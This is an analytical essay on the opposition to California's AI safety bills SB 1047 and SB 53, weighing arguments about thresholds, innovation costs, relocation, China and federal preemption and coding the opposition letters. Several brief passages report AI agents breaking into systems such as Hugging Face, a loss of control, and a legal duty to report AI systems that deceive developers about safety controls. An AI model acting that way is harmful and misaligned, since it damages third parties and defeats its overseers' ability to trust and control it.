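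SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the one based on training cost. Any developer above that compute threshold has some basic reporting duties. Heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet objections.

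SB 53's revenue threshold deals with several of the complaints about SB 1047. Nobody has to estimate cloud prices, and a company can't leave the law's scope by waiting for computing to get cheaper. Startups with little revenue have light duties however much they spend on training. Ramaswamy's argument from Moore's law still applies to SB 53, because more small companies will pass 10^26 operations as prices fall. However, those companies will face only the basic reporting requirements.

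SB 53 does not address Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Like the earlier bill, it leaves out small, specialized models, and it does not consider whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. Bommasani and colleagues had also cautioned against judging AI developers by ordinary measures of company size, because companies such as DeepSeek can be small and still build very capable models. Perhaps Newsom thought a crude threshold was acceptable for a law that mostly requires disclosure, but not for one that could block a release. That distinction would be sensible, but it would mean that SB 1047's requirements mattered more to him than his veto message suggests.

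SB 53 is also harder to update. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass another bill to change them.

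## Objections about innovation costs, relocation and federal authority

Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation", and Y Combinator wrote that its vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup quotes all three letters, but the quoted passages contain no explanation of how the bill would have these effects.

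Other opponents made more specific objections. Compliance might cost small firms proportionally more than large ones, or the largest companies might shape the rules in their own favor. Developers might leave California. Chinese rivals might catch up while California developers worked on compliance. A state might also be the wrong government to regulate a technology that affects national security. Each objection could be true without the others, and some are hard to reconcile.

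### What compliance would have cost

No opponent seems to have published an estimate of how much the bill would cost a developer or how long it would delay a model. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Chamber of Progress (2024) all predicted a slowdown without giving a figure. The numbers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) are about the benefits of AI, such as McKinsey's estimate that generative AI will contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. To use that estimate against the bill, the Chamber would have needed at least a rough estimate of how much of this contribution the bill would prevent.

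Wiener had no figures either. He told reporters that the bill was "not going to in any way impede innovation", which can't have been literally true because the bill required annual audits. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) quotes him and gives the fines as $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, but those were the penalties for cloud operators, and a developer's could have been far higher.

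The argument about small firms is about proportions, so it doesn't need an exact figure. Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, calls the bill a "disastrous regressive tax on AI innovation" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), since large companies already have many lawyers and small ones don't. Suppose the protocol, the tests and the auditor cost a hypothetical $5 million a year. That is 5 percent of a $100 million training run but only half a percent of a $1 billion one. Midha was therefore right that, among the companies the bill covered, the burden would be proportionally heavier for smaller ones. A startup that spent $20 million on training would have paid nothing directly, because the bill didn't cover it.

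Midha thought the $100 million condition would be a burden in itself, because startups would have to work out which costs counted. Under the bill's final text, only computing costs counted.

In the letter for Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy wrote that startups would need expensive outside counsel, and that even well-funded ones "spend most of their money on compute, leaving little for lawyers". His source for this is a news article about why OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year. OpenAI was then the best-known AI developer, so the article is weak evidence about a firm with ten employees. He also worried that a rival could obtain a developer's confidential reports with a public records request. The bill's final text partly addressed this by letting developers redact trade secrets from whatever they published.

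SB 1047 could still have hurt startups indirectly, by raising the prices of the models they buy, reducing the number of open models, or creating uncertainty about the law. Any price increase would probably have been small, because a developer could have spread $5 million over its customers.

Opponents also counted the costs to AI developers but not to the people and companies those developers might harm. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which announced the state's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, says the public should not be "forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Companies that have to repair their systems after an attack, including some startups, pay for someone else's missing safeguards.

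### Whether the giants would have gained

Chamber of Progress and Midha both thought the bill would entrench the largest companies, for different reasons.

Chamber of Progress objected in March 2024 that the bill gave existing models, and models built on them, "special treatment" that would lead to fewer new ones. This appears to mean that someone who modified an existing model could leave the safety duties with its original developer, while someone who trained a rival from scratch took them on. That would have made it more attractive to build on a model from Google or Meta than to compete with it. But in return the incumbents would have been responsible for other people's copies of their models, and the firms that gained most would have been those that couldn't afford a frontier training run anyway.

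Midha predicted that large companies would "shape the definitions to their advantage", and called this "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator would end up serving the industry it oversees. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all wrote to legislators with objections or outright opposition, which would be odd if they expected the bill to benefit them. This doesn't fully answer Midha, because a company can oppose a law and still use it to its advantage once it passes.

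Anthropic, one of the few companies likely to train a covered model, asked for the removal of the Frontier Model Division and got it. This differs from the usual account of regulatory capture, in which a company gets the regulator to work for it, because Anthropic got a proposed regulator removed from the bill. Smaller firms seem to have had influence too. Wiener told a Y Combinator audience that he was open to dropping the division, according to The Markup, and the amendments that removed it also removed the perjury clause that the founders had complained about.

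Neither opponent mentioned a likelier route to regulatory capture. Courts would have compared each developer's protocol with those of similar developers, and the biggest companies would have written most of the protocols available for comparison. A newcomer might have had to meet a standard set by its largest competitors, perhaps one that only they could easily afford.

### The threat to leave

Midha said that "most startups will simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries". Most startups had no covered model, so they would have had no reason to relocate. OpenAI claimed more broadly that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", and quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Neither Midha nor OpenAI offered evidence for these predictions.

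Ramaswamy, of Andreessen Horowitz, cited a trade association's figures showing that California ranked ninth among the states in new tech businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost tech jobs since 2022. He also named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters to, or built major sites in, places like North Carolina and Texas.

The articles he cites for those three date from 2020 and 2021, so none of the companies was reacting to a law about AI. Apple built a campus in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in Cupertino. The company that moved to Houston was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which is separate from HP, and according to the headline in his footnote it moved "to save costs, recruit talent". The job losses came during a wave of layoffs across the tech industry. These examples support the view that California is an expensive place to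 run a business, but they don't show that AI companies in particular leave because of regulation. Chamber of Progress had told legislators that 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in the state.

Ramaswamy's better evidence comes from Europe. In June 2024, Apple said it might delay some AI features in the European Union. In July, Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, there. Both were large, profitable companies, and European law led them to withhold or consider delaying products in a market of about 450 million people.

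Apple blamed a competition law, and Meta's trouble was mostly with privacy rules on using Europeans' data for training, so neither dispute was about a safety law like SB 1047. Apple's main AI features reached European iPhones the following spring. Neither company was based in Europe, and both withheld products rather than relocating. That is evidence for Lofgren's second possibility, that companies might "simply not release models in California", but it doesn't show whether they would relocate.

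### Whether moving would have helped

Whether a company would gain by leaving depends on how far the law reaches. Brice reports that Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any business offering services to Californians, wherever its headquarters. Ramaswamy said that this was wrong.

| How far the bill reaches | Developer moves to Texas | Developer stays and refuses Californian customers |
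|---|---|---|
| It follows sales into California (Wiener's reading) | Keeps every duty while it sells to Californians | Escapes |
| It stops at the state line (Ramaswamy's reading) | Escapes, if the regulated work moves too | Keeps every duty |

On Wiener's reading, the European example is relevant, but the threat to relocate is not credible. Ramaswamy's reading makes the threat credible and the European example irrelevant. An opponent therefore can't fully rely on both arguments, although OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz each present them together.

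Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in California or have any other connection with the state. Read literally, it covered a company in Paris that had never had a Californian customer. Ramaswamy argued that courts wouldn't read it literally, because they presume that a state legislates only for its own territory. He cited a California case in which a court refused to apply the state's labor law to a nonresident's work in other states, even though the employee had sometimes worked in California.

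"Moving" is hard to define for an AI developer. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on machines in Iowa while its researchers worked in San Francisco. If the regulated act is the training run, the company had arguably already left California. If it is the decision to train or the writing of a safety protocol, the company would have to move its researchers, who are the employees California's AI companies find hardest to replace. Ramaswamy doesn't say which kind of move he had in mind.

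Wiener also replied by citing California's 2018 privacy law. He told the Y Combinator audience that when it passed, people in tech had warned that "everyone was going to leave", and "that did not happen". The comparison is fair because the privacy law applies to companies that sell in California wherever they are based, as he said SB 1047 would, so moving away wouldn't have helped anyone escape it. It is weaker as a general claim about regulation, because the privacy law didn't limit what a company could build.

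### The constitutional argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce too much, even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. In a 1970 case about an Arizona order that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there, the Supreme Court said a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike can still be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

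Andreessen Horowitz applied this test and called the burdens "tremendous" and the benefits "essentially nil". If both claims were true, the bill would easily fail. Ramaswamy supported the claim about burdens with a list of duties but didn't estimate what any of them would cost. He supported the claim about benefits with his argument from existing criminal law, but that law does little about attackers whom prison doesn't deter.

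He was right that courts can still strike down a state law for burdening interstate commerce too heavily. Six of the nine justices accepted this in the 2023 case he cited, which concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement. But California won that case, even though nearly all of the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere and the ban in effect told farmers in Iowa how to house their animals if they wanted Californian customers. The ruling would have been a good precedent for SB 1047, which would have set conditions for AI companies in a similar way.

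Ramaswamy's two legal arguments also weaken each other somewhat. If the bill applies only within California, it doesn't affect developers in the other 49 states, and it burdens interstate commerce only through its effect on Californian companies that sell elsewhere. That effect could still be large, because so many leading developers are in California. But it would mainly be a burden that California chose to put on its own industry, which voters there can judge.

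No court ruled on any of this, because Newsom vetoed the bill.

### China

The China argument has three premises: the bill would slow American developers, it wouldn't slow Chinese ones, and the American lead is small enough for the difference to matter. Andreessen Horowitz cited a newspaper report that Chinese companies were closing the gap, and said this was "the worst time" for new burdens. OpenAI argued that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China.

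DeepSeek's release of R1, five months after OpenAI's letter, supported the third step. The missing cost figures matter most for the first step. A two-week delay for testing would matter little against a six-month lead, but a three-month delay would use up half of it. No opponent said which delay was more likely.

The second step also depends on the law's reach. As Wiener read the bill, a Chinese company selling access to a covered model in California would have had the same duties as OpenAI. It could have avoided them by publishing the weights and doing no business in the state, which is roughly what the strongest Chinese developers later did.

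Opponents also did not mention the bill's duty to guard a model's weights against theft, which would have protected the American lead. A Chinese agency would gain far more from copying a finished model than from any delay in American testing.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. He noted that three of the top six were already Chinese. The bill failed, and Chinese open models took the lead anyway. This doesn't refute Stoica's prediction, which was about what would happen if the bill passed. But if it had passed and the same thing had happened, people would have blamed the bill for a result that didn't require it.

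### Why OpenAI wanted Washington in charge

OpenAI's main argument goes like this:

1. AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. That makes frontier models a matter of national security.
3. Federal agencies have the expertise and the resources for national security.
4. So the federal government, and not California, should regulate frontier models.

If step 1 is false, the federal agencies have no national security problem to handle. OpenAI's argument is therefore inconsistent with Midha's view that worries about AI safety are "largely science fiction and theoretical". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, saying that the bill would "duplicate the federal efforts" and add to a patchwork of state rules. But these are inconveniences, and a state might reasonably accept some inconvenience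 to prevent a catastrophe.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three, because it also assumes that the federal government will act. The more dangerous AI is, the stronger the case for federal agencies, but the worse the result if Congress does nothing after persuading the states not to act either.

OpenAI offered evidence that federal action was under way, citing President Biden's executive order, voluntary commitments by the leading labs, and "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". It named three bills that it supported. It said one would give Congress's backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would pay for AI education. None of the three would have required developers to test their models. The Republican platform had already promised to repeal the executive order, as The Markup reported a week before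 OpenAI wrote, and President Trump did so five months later.

Kwon compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. Congress took charge of interstate telephone service with a 1934 law that created an agency to enforce it, and California kept regulating local calls. Congress has passed no comprehensive internet privacy law, and California wrote its own. Both examples suggest that federal authority follows from a federal statute, so they are a poor reason for a state to hold off on regulating AI before one exists.

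Newsom vetoed the bill but rejected this argument, which was the main one made by the bill's most prominent corporate opponent. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes at length, he disagreed with people who said California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted – especially absent federal action by Congress".

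### SB 53 and its opponents

In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill based on the recommendations of the group Newsom convened after the veto. The Senate passed it 37–0, and Newsom signed it that September. The table compares it with SB 1047's final text. The details for SB 53 come from the Assembly committee's analysis and *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Wiener's office the week after the bill passed.

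| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Write one that meets a standard of reasonable care, follow it, and publish a redacted copy | Write one, follow it, and publish a redacted copy. The developer chooses the standards |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None. A July 2025 amendment would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped it |
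| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Money | Penalties tied to the cost of computing, plus damages | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, and no new liability for harm |

The bill also protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute. Unlike SB 1047, it requires developers to report an AI system that deceives them about how well their safety controls are working, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

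Chamber of Progress opposed this bill too, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of tech associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, while legislators were still amending the bill. According to a Korean news report (김, 2026, *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, urged the governor not to enact any AI law that could drive startups out of the state. He also warned about China, as OpenAI had in 2024. He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or an agreement with a federal agency.

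By then SB 53 already had a revenue threshold, which the Assembly committee had added in July to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Its text therefore gave even less support than SB 1047's to the objection that it threatened startups. The objections about relocation and China had barely changed, although SB 53 was much milder. This suggests that those objections never depended much on what SB 1047 said, and they apply to almost any state law on the subject.

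OpenAI's European proposal is also hard to reconcile with the argument that Andreessen Horowitz based on Meta's withdrawal. European law goes further than SB 53 in several respects, yet OpenAI agreed to the code of practice and stayed in the market, while Meta refused to sign it.

### Whether anyone left

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and no frontier developer appears to have left the state because of the law. Elon Musk blamed the best-known departures, those of X and SpaceX, on a California law about gender identity in schools. He announced in July 2024 that both would move their headquarters to Texas, and he endorsed SB 1047 about six weeks later.

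This is only weak evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 leaves out the liability, the ban on release and the shutdown duty that opponents had feared most. Wiener's office said it "codifies" voluntary commitments that the large developers had already made, so it probably added little cost for companies that were keeping them. If developers had left anyway, that would have been strong evidence for the opponents, because even a disclosure law would have driven companies out. Their staying mostly shows that Chamber of Progress and OpenAI were wrong to worry about SB 53.

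The break-in at Hugging Face triggered none of the reporting rules in SB 53, the lighter law, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered a loss of control that damaged someone's property, but the enacted text covers only one that causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 might have required a report. Bonta has had to rely on subpoenas instead, and he accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

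On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major lab to ask for changes to the law.

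The request undercuts one of Andreessen Horowitz's arguments about innovation. Ramaswamy wrote that American tech succeeded because companies were free to research and develop "largely unfettered by regulation" until they released a product, and that SB 1047 would end this by regulating developers directly. OpenAI, one of the companies he was defending, now wants a state to regulate models before release. It has chosen a narrow definition that closely fits an accident it has already had, so the request would burden OpenAI less than it might seem, and it would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

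### Federal preemption since 2025

OpenAI also gave up its position that California and other states should leave frontier AI regulation to the federal government. It still wants a national standard but now supports "reverse federalism", according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under this approach, states adopt compatible rules on core safeguards while Congress has passed no meaningful law, and those rules could later become the basis of a national standard.

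Compatible rules would also answer much of the complaint about a patchwork, though fifty different state laws would be a burden. New York, the second state to act, enacted its frontier AI law in December 2025 after amending it to follow California's SB 53 closely. A company that complies with one has already done most of what the other requires.

Others in the industry and in Washington want federal law to override state law, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a large sum to Leading the Future, a political fund that 김 describes as campaigning for a single federal rule. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. One of the grounds it named was interference with interstate commerce, the argument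 Ramaswamy had made against SB 1047.

Two members of Congress have since proposed preempting state AI laws in exchange for federal safety rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected.

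In July Obernolte introduced part of the plan as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would also require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors say uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

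The federal FRONTIER Act includes, in some form, SB 1047's written protocol, outside auditor and duty to report incidents. Obernolte says these provisions will give developers "clear rules of the road". An opponent who objected in 2024 only because California was the wrong government should welcome the federal bill, but one who thought that audits and protocols would cripple startups should oppose it for the same reasons as before.

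OpenAI told Wiener that federal policy should replace his bill. More than two years later, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026). An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge state laws in court or attach conditions to some federal money, but it can't repeal a state statute. To override one, the administration needs a judge who accepts its constitutional argument, an existing federal law that preempts the state's, or a new law from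 Congress.

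## The documents side by side and how independent they are

The people who wrote against SB 1047 usually objected on several grounds, and many had read one another's letters before writing their own. A count of their objections can be misleading if it doesn't separate the writers who had examined the bill from those who were repeating someone else.

### Thirteen documents in one table

The table codes thirteen opposition documents whose full text is public. Two of them are late letters to Newsom from business groups. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, wrote on August 30. CalChamber (2024) wrote on September 6 with thirteen other associations.

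The letters in the last column stand for the premise families: risk and benefit (R), liability (L), open models (O), thresholds (T), and innovation and jurisdiction (I). A question mark means the risk code is doubtful, and the next column gives the other code a careful reader might choose.

| Date (2024) | Document | Author type | Risk stance | Other defensible code | Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
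| Undated | Context Fund | Policy group | Wrong priority? | Silent, or denies as well | R, L, O, T, I |
| June | International Center for Law & Economics coalition | Policy groups | Silent | | L, O, T, I |
| August 2 | Andreessen Horowitz | Investor | Silent? | Accepts | R, L, O, T, I |
| August 6 | Li | Academic | Wrong priority? | Silent or accepts | R, L, O, T, I |
| August 7 | Lofgren, posted by House Science Committee Democrats | Member of Congress | Evidence lacking; wrong priority | | R, L, O, I |
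| August 9 | CalChamber | Business association | Silent | | L, O, I |
| August 19 | Lofgren and Eshoo | Members of Congress | Evidence lacking; wrong priority | | R, O, I |
| August 21 | OpenAI | AI company | Accepts | | I |
| August 22 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Business association | Silent | | O, I |
| August 27 | Eight groups, posted by R Street Institute | Business associations and policy groups | Evidence lacking; denies? | Evidence lacking only | R, L, T, I |
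| August 30 | SIIA and CTA | Business associations | Silent? | Accepts | R, L, I |
| September 6 | CalChamber coalition | Business associations | Evidence lacking? | Accepts | R, L, O, T, I |
| September | *Open Letter* | Individual signers | Silent? | Evidence lacking | R, O, I |

Business associations wrote five of the thirteen documents, counting the mixed group of eight. Members of Congress wrote two, and policy groups wrote two. The other four came from an investor, an AI company, an academic and a list of individual signers.

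All thirteen documents contain arguments about innovation or jurisdiction. Ten contain arguments about open models, nine about liability, nine about risk and benefit, and six about the thresholds. OpenAI is the only author to use only one of these families of argument.

Only the policy groups, the academic and the members of Congress argue that the bill had its priorities wrong. The business associations in the table, the investor and the AI company do not, perhaps because a technology association has little to gain by asking for laws on bias and deepfakes instead.

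Seven of the documents have a disputed risk code. The CalChamber coalition told Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent", which could mean either that nobody has shown them to be real or only that they are some way off. The same letter warns about "dangerous models developed elsewhere", so the coalition apparently thinks models can be dangerous. SIIA and CTA call AI safety "a critical issue" but name no catastrophe. Context Fund complains that the bill misses "threats from less advanced models", but it also reprints LeCun's remark about "fringe AI doomers", which would count as a denial if quotations were coded.

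| Risk stance | Documents as coded | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Evidence lacking | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong priority | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Denies | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Silent | 6 | 3 | 8 |

Silence about the risk is the most common stance as coded, but a stricter or more generous reader could halve the number of documents in that group. The number that accept the risk could be as low as one or as high as five. The only finding that holds on every reading is that outright denial is rare.

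These counts come from a chosen set of documents. Nobody has a complete list of opposition documents to sample from, so the counts have no margin of error. The set leans toward organizations that post their letters online, and it leaves out Google, Meta and Y Combinator, whose letters reached the public mostly through press quotations. Adding Anthropic's "Support If Amended" letter would raise "accepts" to two, and adding Ng's op-ed in TIME would raise "evidence lacking" to five.

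### The messages to Newsom

The September *Open Letter* lists 228 signatories, but four people appear twice, so 224 people signed. Below the names are 88 messages to the governor. Twelve are placeholders that the web form seems to have filled in, reading "This is a message from" and the signer's name, and two come from people not on the list. That leaves 74 signers, a third of the 224, who wrote their own messages.

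Under the same coding rules, 60 of the 76 real messages don't mention catastrophic risk. Eight say that evidence is lacking, four deny the risk, three say that the priorities are wrong, and two accept the risk. (One message has two codes.) Two of the four denials and three of the eight complaints about evidence are doubtful cases. It is unsurprising that most messages don't mention the risk, because many are a single line, such as "Let science happen."

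The firm denials come from Ron Williams, chief executive of the AI company Kindo, who wrote that nobody knows a way to create a dangerous AI, and Brian Holtz, a software engineer at Walmart, who predicted that "AI panic will look silly by 2028". The doubtful ones come from a manager who called AI "overblown marketing" and a researcher who referred to "made up scenarios". Zachary Kallenborn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked for a veto even though he wrote that "AI risks are worth worry". He argued that experts should characterize the risks better before legislators act.

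The institutional documents contain no firm denial and one doubtful one, which the eight groups took from a press release. The sample is too small to show that individuals say what organizations only think. If each of the thirteen documents had the same 2-in-76 chance of containing a firm denial, the chance of finding none would still be 71 percent. There is stronger evidence of a difference in tone. Signers wrote of "doomsayers" and a "cult", words that none of the institutional authors used in their own voice.

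The messages also differ from the letters in subject. Sixteen of the 76 messages defend open models, but only Williams objects to measuring a model by the computing used to train it. In contrast, six of the thirteen documents attack the thresholds. Most signers predict what the bill would do, but Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, reported that his company had already begun moving its offices out of California because of SB 1047. That is better evidence about relocation than most of the letters offered, though it concerns one firm.

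The 224 signers are not all independent of one another either. Seven came from Black Forest Labs, an image-model company that Andreessen Horowitz had funded, six from Kindo and five from the Abundance Institute. Two of the eleven messages that deny the risk or call the evidence lacking came from Kindo. Three messages contain the words "This bill will kill open-source development of models", and the message from an IBM director shares most of a sentence with one from a signer called Ornias DMF. People often paste from a common draft when asked to write to a politician, and doing so does not mean they are insincere.

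### Who cited whom

The longer letters borrowed from one another more openly, mostly through a few members of Congress. On August 15, Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters and four other House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill, which Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described as a rare move into state politics. They told him that the bill had "very little public safety benefit" (quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, followed a day later.

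| Date (2024) | Who wrote | Whom they cited |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Eight House members | Li |
| August 16 | Pelosi | Li and Lofgren |
| August 19 | Lofgren and Eshoo | The August 15 letter, which both had signed |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Lofgren, Pelosi and the August 15 letter |
| August 22 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Lofgren and Khanna |
| August 27 | Eight groups | The August 15 letter and Context Fund, one of the eight |
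| August 30 | SIIA and CTA | The August 15 letter |
| September 6 | CalChamber coalition | Pelosi |

The link to Lofgren comes from the Office of Nancy Pelosi's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The links to Li come from an article, quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, that says both the House members and Pelosi cited her prominently. Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher".

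Six of the seven documents in the coded table dated after August 15 cite a member of Congress. They mostly cite these politicians as authorities, not for any evidence the politicians had gathered. OpenAI, for example, quotes Lofgren's warning that companies might avoid California. Lofgren supported that warning with a Verge story about Meta withholding a model from Europe. Andreessen Horowitz had cited the same story five days earlier. So the evidence for the prediction in all three letters is one news report of one company's decision.

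The eight groups' use of Context Fund is more circular. Their letter to Newsom cites Context Fund's page for the claim that "so many California technologists" opposed the bill. Context Fund had signed the letter, and its page quotes Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, another signer. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced the letter and presented it as following "growing opposition" from Pelosi and other members of Congress.

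Some borrowing is uncited. The August 6 letter from the venture capital association NVCA (2024) opens its case with 27 consecutive words that also appear in the June letter from Chilson and his co-signers, including the warning of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation". Both letters call the bill the "Systems Act", as does a letter from the startup advocacy group Engine (2024) also dated August 6, although the name in the final text is "Models Act". The authors may have copied from one another or worked from a shared draft.

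Some organizations and individuals signed more than one letter. The women business owners' group NAWBO-CA (2024) sent legislators a letter in August and then joined the CalChamber coalition in September. NVCA did the same, and NVCA (2024) wrote to Newsom again six days later on its own. Five of the ten people who signed the June letter also signed the *Open Letter*.

### Why five letters are not five pieces of evidence

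On August 7 Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms "to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), guidance that did not yet exist. Two days later CalChamber passed this on to its members, attributing it to her, and the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) put it in its own statement. The House members' letter the following week was the fourth document to contain the claim.

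The claim was out of date in all four documents, because since June 20 the text had required developers only to consider such guidance. The L.A. Area Chamber's president, Maria Salinas, also left out the words about NIST issuing the guidance. Her version said firms would have to adhere to NIST itself, "which does not yet exist", although NIST was founded in 1901. Someone working from the bill would have been unlikely to write that sentence. People who make the same odd error have probably used the same source, whereas people who read a text correctly will agree even if they work independently.

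A calculation shows how much evidence is lost when people copy one another. Suppose a careful reader is three times as likely to report a flaw in a bill when the flaw exists as when it doesn't, and the odds of a flaw start out even.

| Who reports the flaw | Odds that it is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reader | 3 to 1 | 75 percent |
| Two who read the bill separately | 9 to 1 | 90 percent |
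| Five who read it separately | 243 to 1 | 99.6 percent |
| One who read it and four who copied | 3 to 1 | 75 percent |

Most real cases fall between the last two rows. Lofgren has a committee staff of scientists and lawyers, and someone who repeats her claim after checking the text adds a little evidence for it. In this case, checking the text would have exposed the mistake.

Five letters are still good evidence that five organizations opposed the bill, and a governor has reasons to care about that. But they are misleading if read as separate confirmations that the bill did what they describe.

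Garrison Lovely, a journalist who favored the bill, thinks the borrowing had a single origin. In *Lies and deception*, he and a co-author accuse Andreessen Horowitz of starting false claims that more reputable people then "laundered" until others repeated them as fact. The timing fits, since the firm was publicly attacking the bill by June, and Li and Lofgren made similar points about open models and kill switches in August. But Lovely shows no message or draft that the firm sent to either of them. Anyone who read the July text and worried about open models could have come up with the kill switch objection on their own, because the wording was faulty.

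### What the letters cite, compared with federal comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger set of documents, 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It used a language model to extract every citation and compared different kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

Businesses included fewer citations than any other kind of organization. Governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Businesses cited 83 percent fewer research articles than web pages. Trade associations were no more likely than businesses to cite research, but they cited legal sources about three times as often.

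Only three of the thirteen documents about SB 1047 cite a research article, and two of those come from members of Congress. The third is Andreessen Horowitz's letter, which cites one article, about financial disclosures. More than half of the letter's 42 footnotes cite the bill, statutes, court cases and other legal material, which is closer to how trade associations cite. The eight groups cite a web summary of the Bath study, not the study itself. Li's op-ed has no references, which is normal for a newspaper or magazine.

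Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of the 779 commenters they examined cited their own organization's work at least once. Of these commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all such citations, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. In the SB 1047 set, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites itself in two of its six footnotes. Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and Eshoo, and the eight groups each cite themselves once, so self-citation is not limited to industry here either.

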